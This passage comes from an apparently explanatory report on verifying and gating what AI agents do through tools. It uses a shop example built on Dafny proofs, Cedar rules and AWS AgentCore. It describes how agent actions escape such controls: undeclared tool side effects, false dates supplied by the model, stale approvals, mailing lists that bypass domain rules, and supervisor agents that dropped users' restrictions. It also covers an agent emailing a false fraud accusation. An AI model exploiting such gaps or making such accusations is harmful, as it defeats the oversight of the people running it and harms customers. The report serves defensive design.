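1. The abstract system obeys the limits whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
2. The two systems start in matching states, and every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding outside effect.
3. If the abstract step is within the limits, so is the detailed step that matches it.

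By induction, the detailed model obeys the limits for action sequences of any length. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, accepted all the final proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the agent. Its compiler then turned the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted effects.

The result also holds for more capable models, because they have the same four kinds of action to choose from.

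Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployed system could still fail: the proof that the two descriptions match might fail, an outside effect might bypass the framework, or the stated limits might not capture what people intended. Dafny would report the first, but no proof checker detects the other two, which correspond to the shop's two remaining problems.

They call the assumption that nothing bypasses the framework "effect exclusivity". It means assuming that no other code accesses files or the network directly, and that the operating system and hardware have no faults. The detailed model also leaves out timing and concurrency. They therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from failures at those lower levels.

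The strength of the result depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the four actions were "run any command", the proof would still hold, but it would rule out very little of what the agent could do. PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a framework with dozens of kinds of action.

### What tools actually do

The shop has proved that the gateway allows `SendEmail` calls only to addresses at shop.example. If `ProcessRefund` also emails a receipt to the customer, that message leaves the shop without calling `SendEmail`, so R7 never applies to it. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the arguments to `SendEmail`, and the shop had read it as covering all email.

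The receipt is probably harmless, but other side effects may not be. Companies are connecting tools faster than anyone can examine them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which many agents connect to tools, offers only a few optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool come with labels for whether it reads, writes or executes, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A policy could then block confidential data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and refer the decision to a person when a label is "unsure".

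This moves trust from the tool's description to its labels. Doshi and colleagues think a company can rely on labels for tools it built itself, but tools from an open market would need a trusted vendor or some form of certification. They hope software will eventually be able to check some labels against the tool's code. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers a system in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature establishes who wrote the definition and that nobody has changed it since. It would catch a change to the tool's declared arguments after approval, but it doesn't establish that the definition is true.

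The alternative is to observe effects. Sistla and colleagues' Tether, described earlier, runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system and applies its rules to what the command did. It therefore doesn't need an accurate description of each command, but it still has to recognize the effects. Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey confine the tool server, which blocks undeclared effects even if nobody anticipated them.

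The shop can do a simpler version before deployment by calling each tool in a test environment and recording every database row that changes and every outside address the tool contacts. It then adds any effect missing from the tool's description to the model used for the escalation search. The test can miss effects that occur only in unusual cases, so the shop still needs confinement.

### False and outdated data

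Cedar can return the wrong decision if the data it receives is false. SymCert's theorems, for instance, assume that the gateway supplies complete, well-formed records, but a well-formed record can still be false.

AWS says one of its example rules will deny any refund issued more than 90 days after the order date. But the rule reads that date from `context.input`, which holds the arguments the model wrote. If the model confuses two orders and supplies the wrong date, the gateway will apply the rule correctly to that date and could allow a late refund.

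The refund amount also comes from the model, but a limit on it is reliable because the tool pays whatever amount the call contains, so a call for 80 dollars can't result in a payment of 800. Nothing ties the date in the call to the real order, so the gateway should look up the date in the order's record. More generally, the shop can list each value its rules use and note who supplies it. The agent can supply values that determine what the tool does, but values that describe the world, such as a date, a tier or an approval, should come from a source the agent can't write to.

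True data can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while somebody changes the contact or withdraws the approval, so the gateway's decision is no longer right when the message goes out. They also point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. At the shop, a 600-dollar refund might go through while the confirmation gets lost, and the agent might then try again, with R4 permitting both calls.

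The shop can reduce these risks by checking the rules again just before a delayed action takes effect. It can also give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a system that identifies the exact object of a request before deciding whether to allow it, then confirms at the time of use that the operation reaches that object.

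### Restrictions that change meaning on the way

A request often passes through several components after the gateway, and a restriction can lose its intended effect at any of them. For example, R7 requires the recipient's domain to be shop.example. Suppose the shop has a mailing list at that domain, and its dozen members include staff from a delivery company. The gateway treats the list's address as internal, but the mail server sends the message to every member, including those outside the shop, even though both components work as designed.

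Zhou and Zhang treat this as a general problem of agent workflows. A policy that limits a report to one approved recipient has to constrain every agent that handles the report and every tool that could release it. Permission at one boundary, such as reading a document, doesn't imply permission at the next, such as sending it to an outside service for processing. The same problem appeared in the earlier experiments with hierarchies of agents, where supervisors dropped users' plain-language restrictions when they divided up the work.

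The usual protection is to enforce the restriction again where the effect happens. After expanding the mailing lists, the shop's mail server can refuse to deliver anything from the agent's account to an outside address. This duplicates R7 but is useful because the two components work from different information.

### Harm done entirely within the rules

Even if the rules are right, the gateway sees every call and each tool works as described, the agent can still send a colleague at shop.example an email that wrongly accuses a customer of fraud. The domain is correct, so R8 permits the message and R7 does not block it. Moon and Varshney exclude such harms from their method's scope because whether a message is true or manipulative depends on its meaning, not on the kind of action that sends it.

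AWS sells separate products for the two problems. According to AWS, Policy in AgentCore governs what an agent may do, while the automated reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails compare the content of a model's output with business rules. The Guardrails checks could catch an email that promises a 120-day refund period when the shop's policy is 90 days. They could not test the fraud accusation, because no business rule determines whether a particular customer is honest.

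A second model could check each email for accusations, private details or abuse. Doshi and colleagues accept that such reviewers make an agent more reliable but say they offer no guarantee. In the calendar example, the reviewer would have to infer from an appointment's title that the appointment was private. The reviewer might also block harmless messages.

Another option is to narrow the tool so that there is less content to judge. Doshi and colleagues suggest allowing emails without further confirmation if they use approved templates. If the shop's `SendEmail` took a template name and an order number instead of free text, the agent could no longer write an accusation, and an ordinary Cedar rule could control which templates it used. However, the agent couldn't answer a question that no template covers. The shop could keep free text for those questions and have a person read each message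 before it is sent, which is practical if such cases are rare.

Whether a refund does harm usually depends on the facts behind the request, as with the invented story about the broken kettle. A limit on each refund caps the individual loss, and a daily limit caps the total. Beyond those limits, the shop has to rely on finding and reversing mistakes. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterward. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. The shop can hold a refund for an hour and cancel it before paying, but it can't recall an email once somebody has read it, so it has more reason to check an email's content before sending it.
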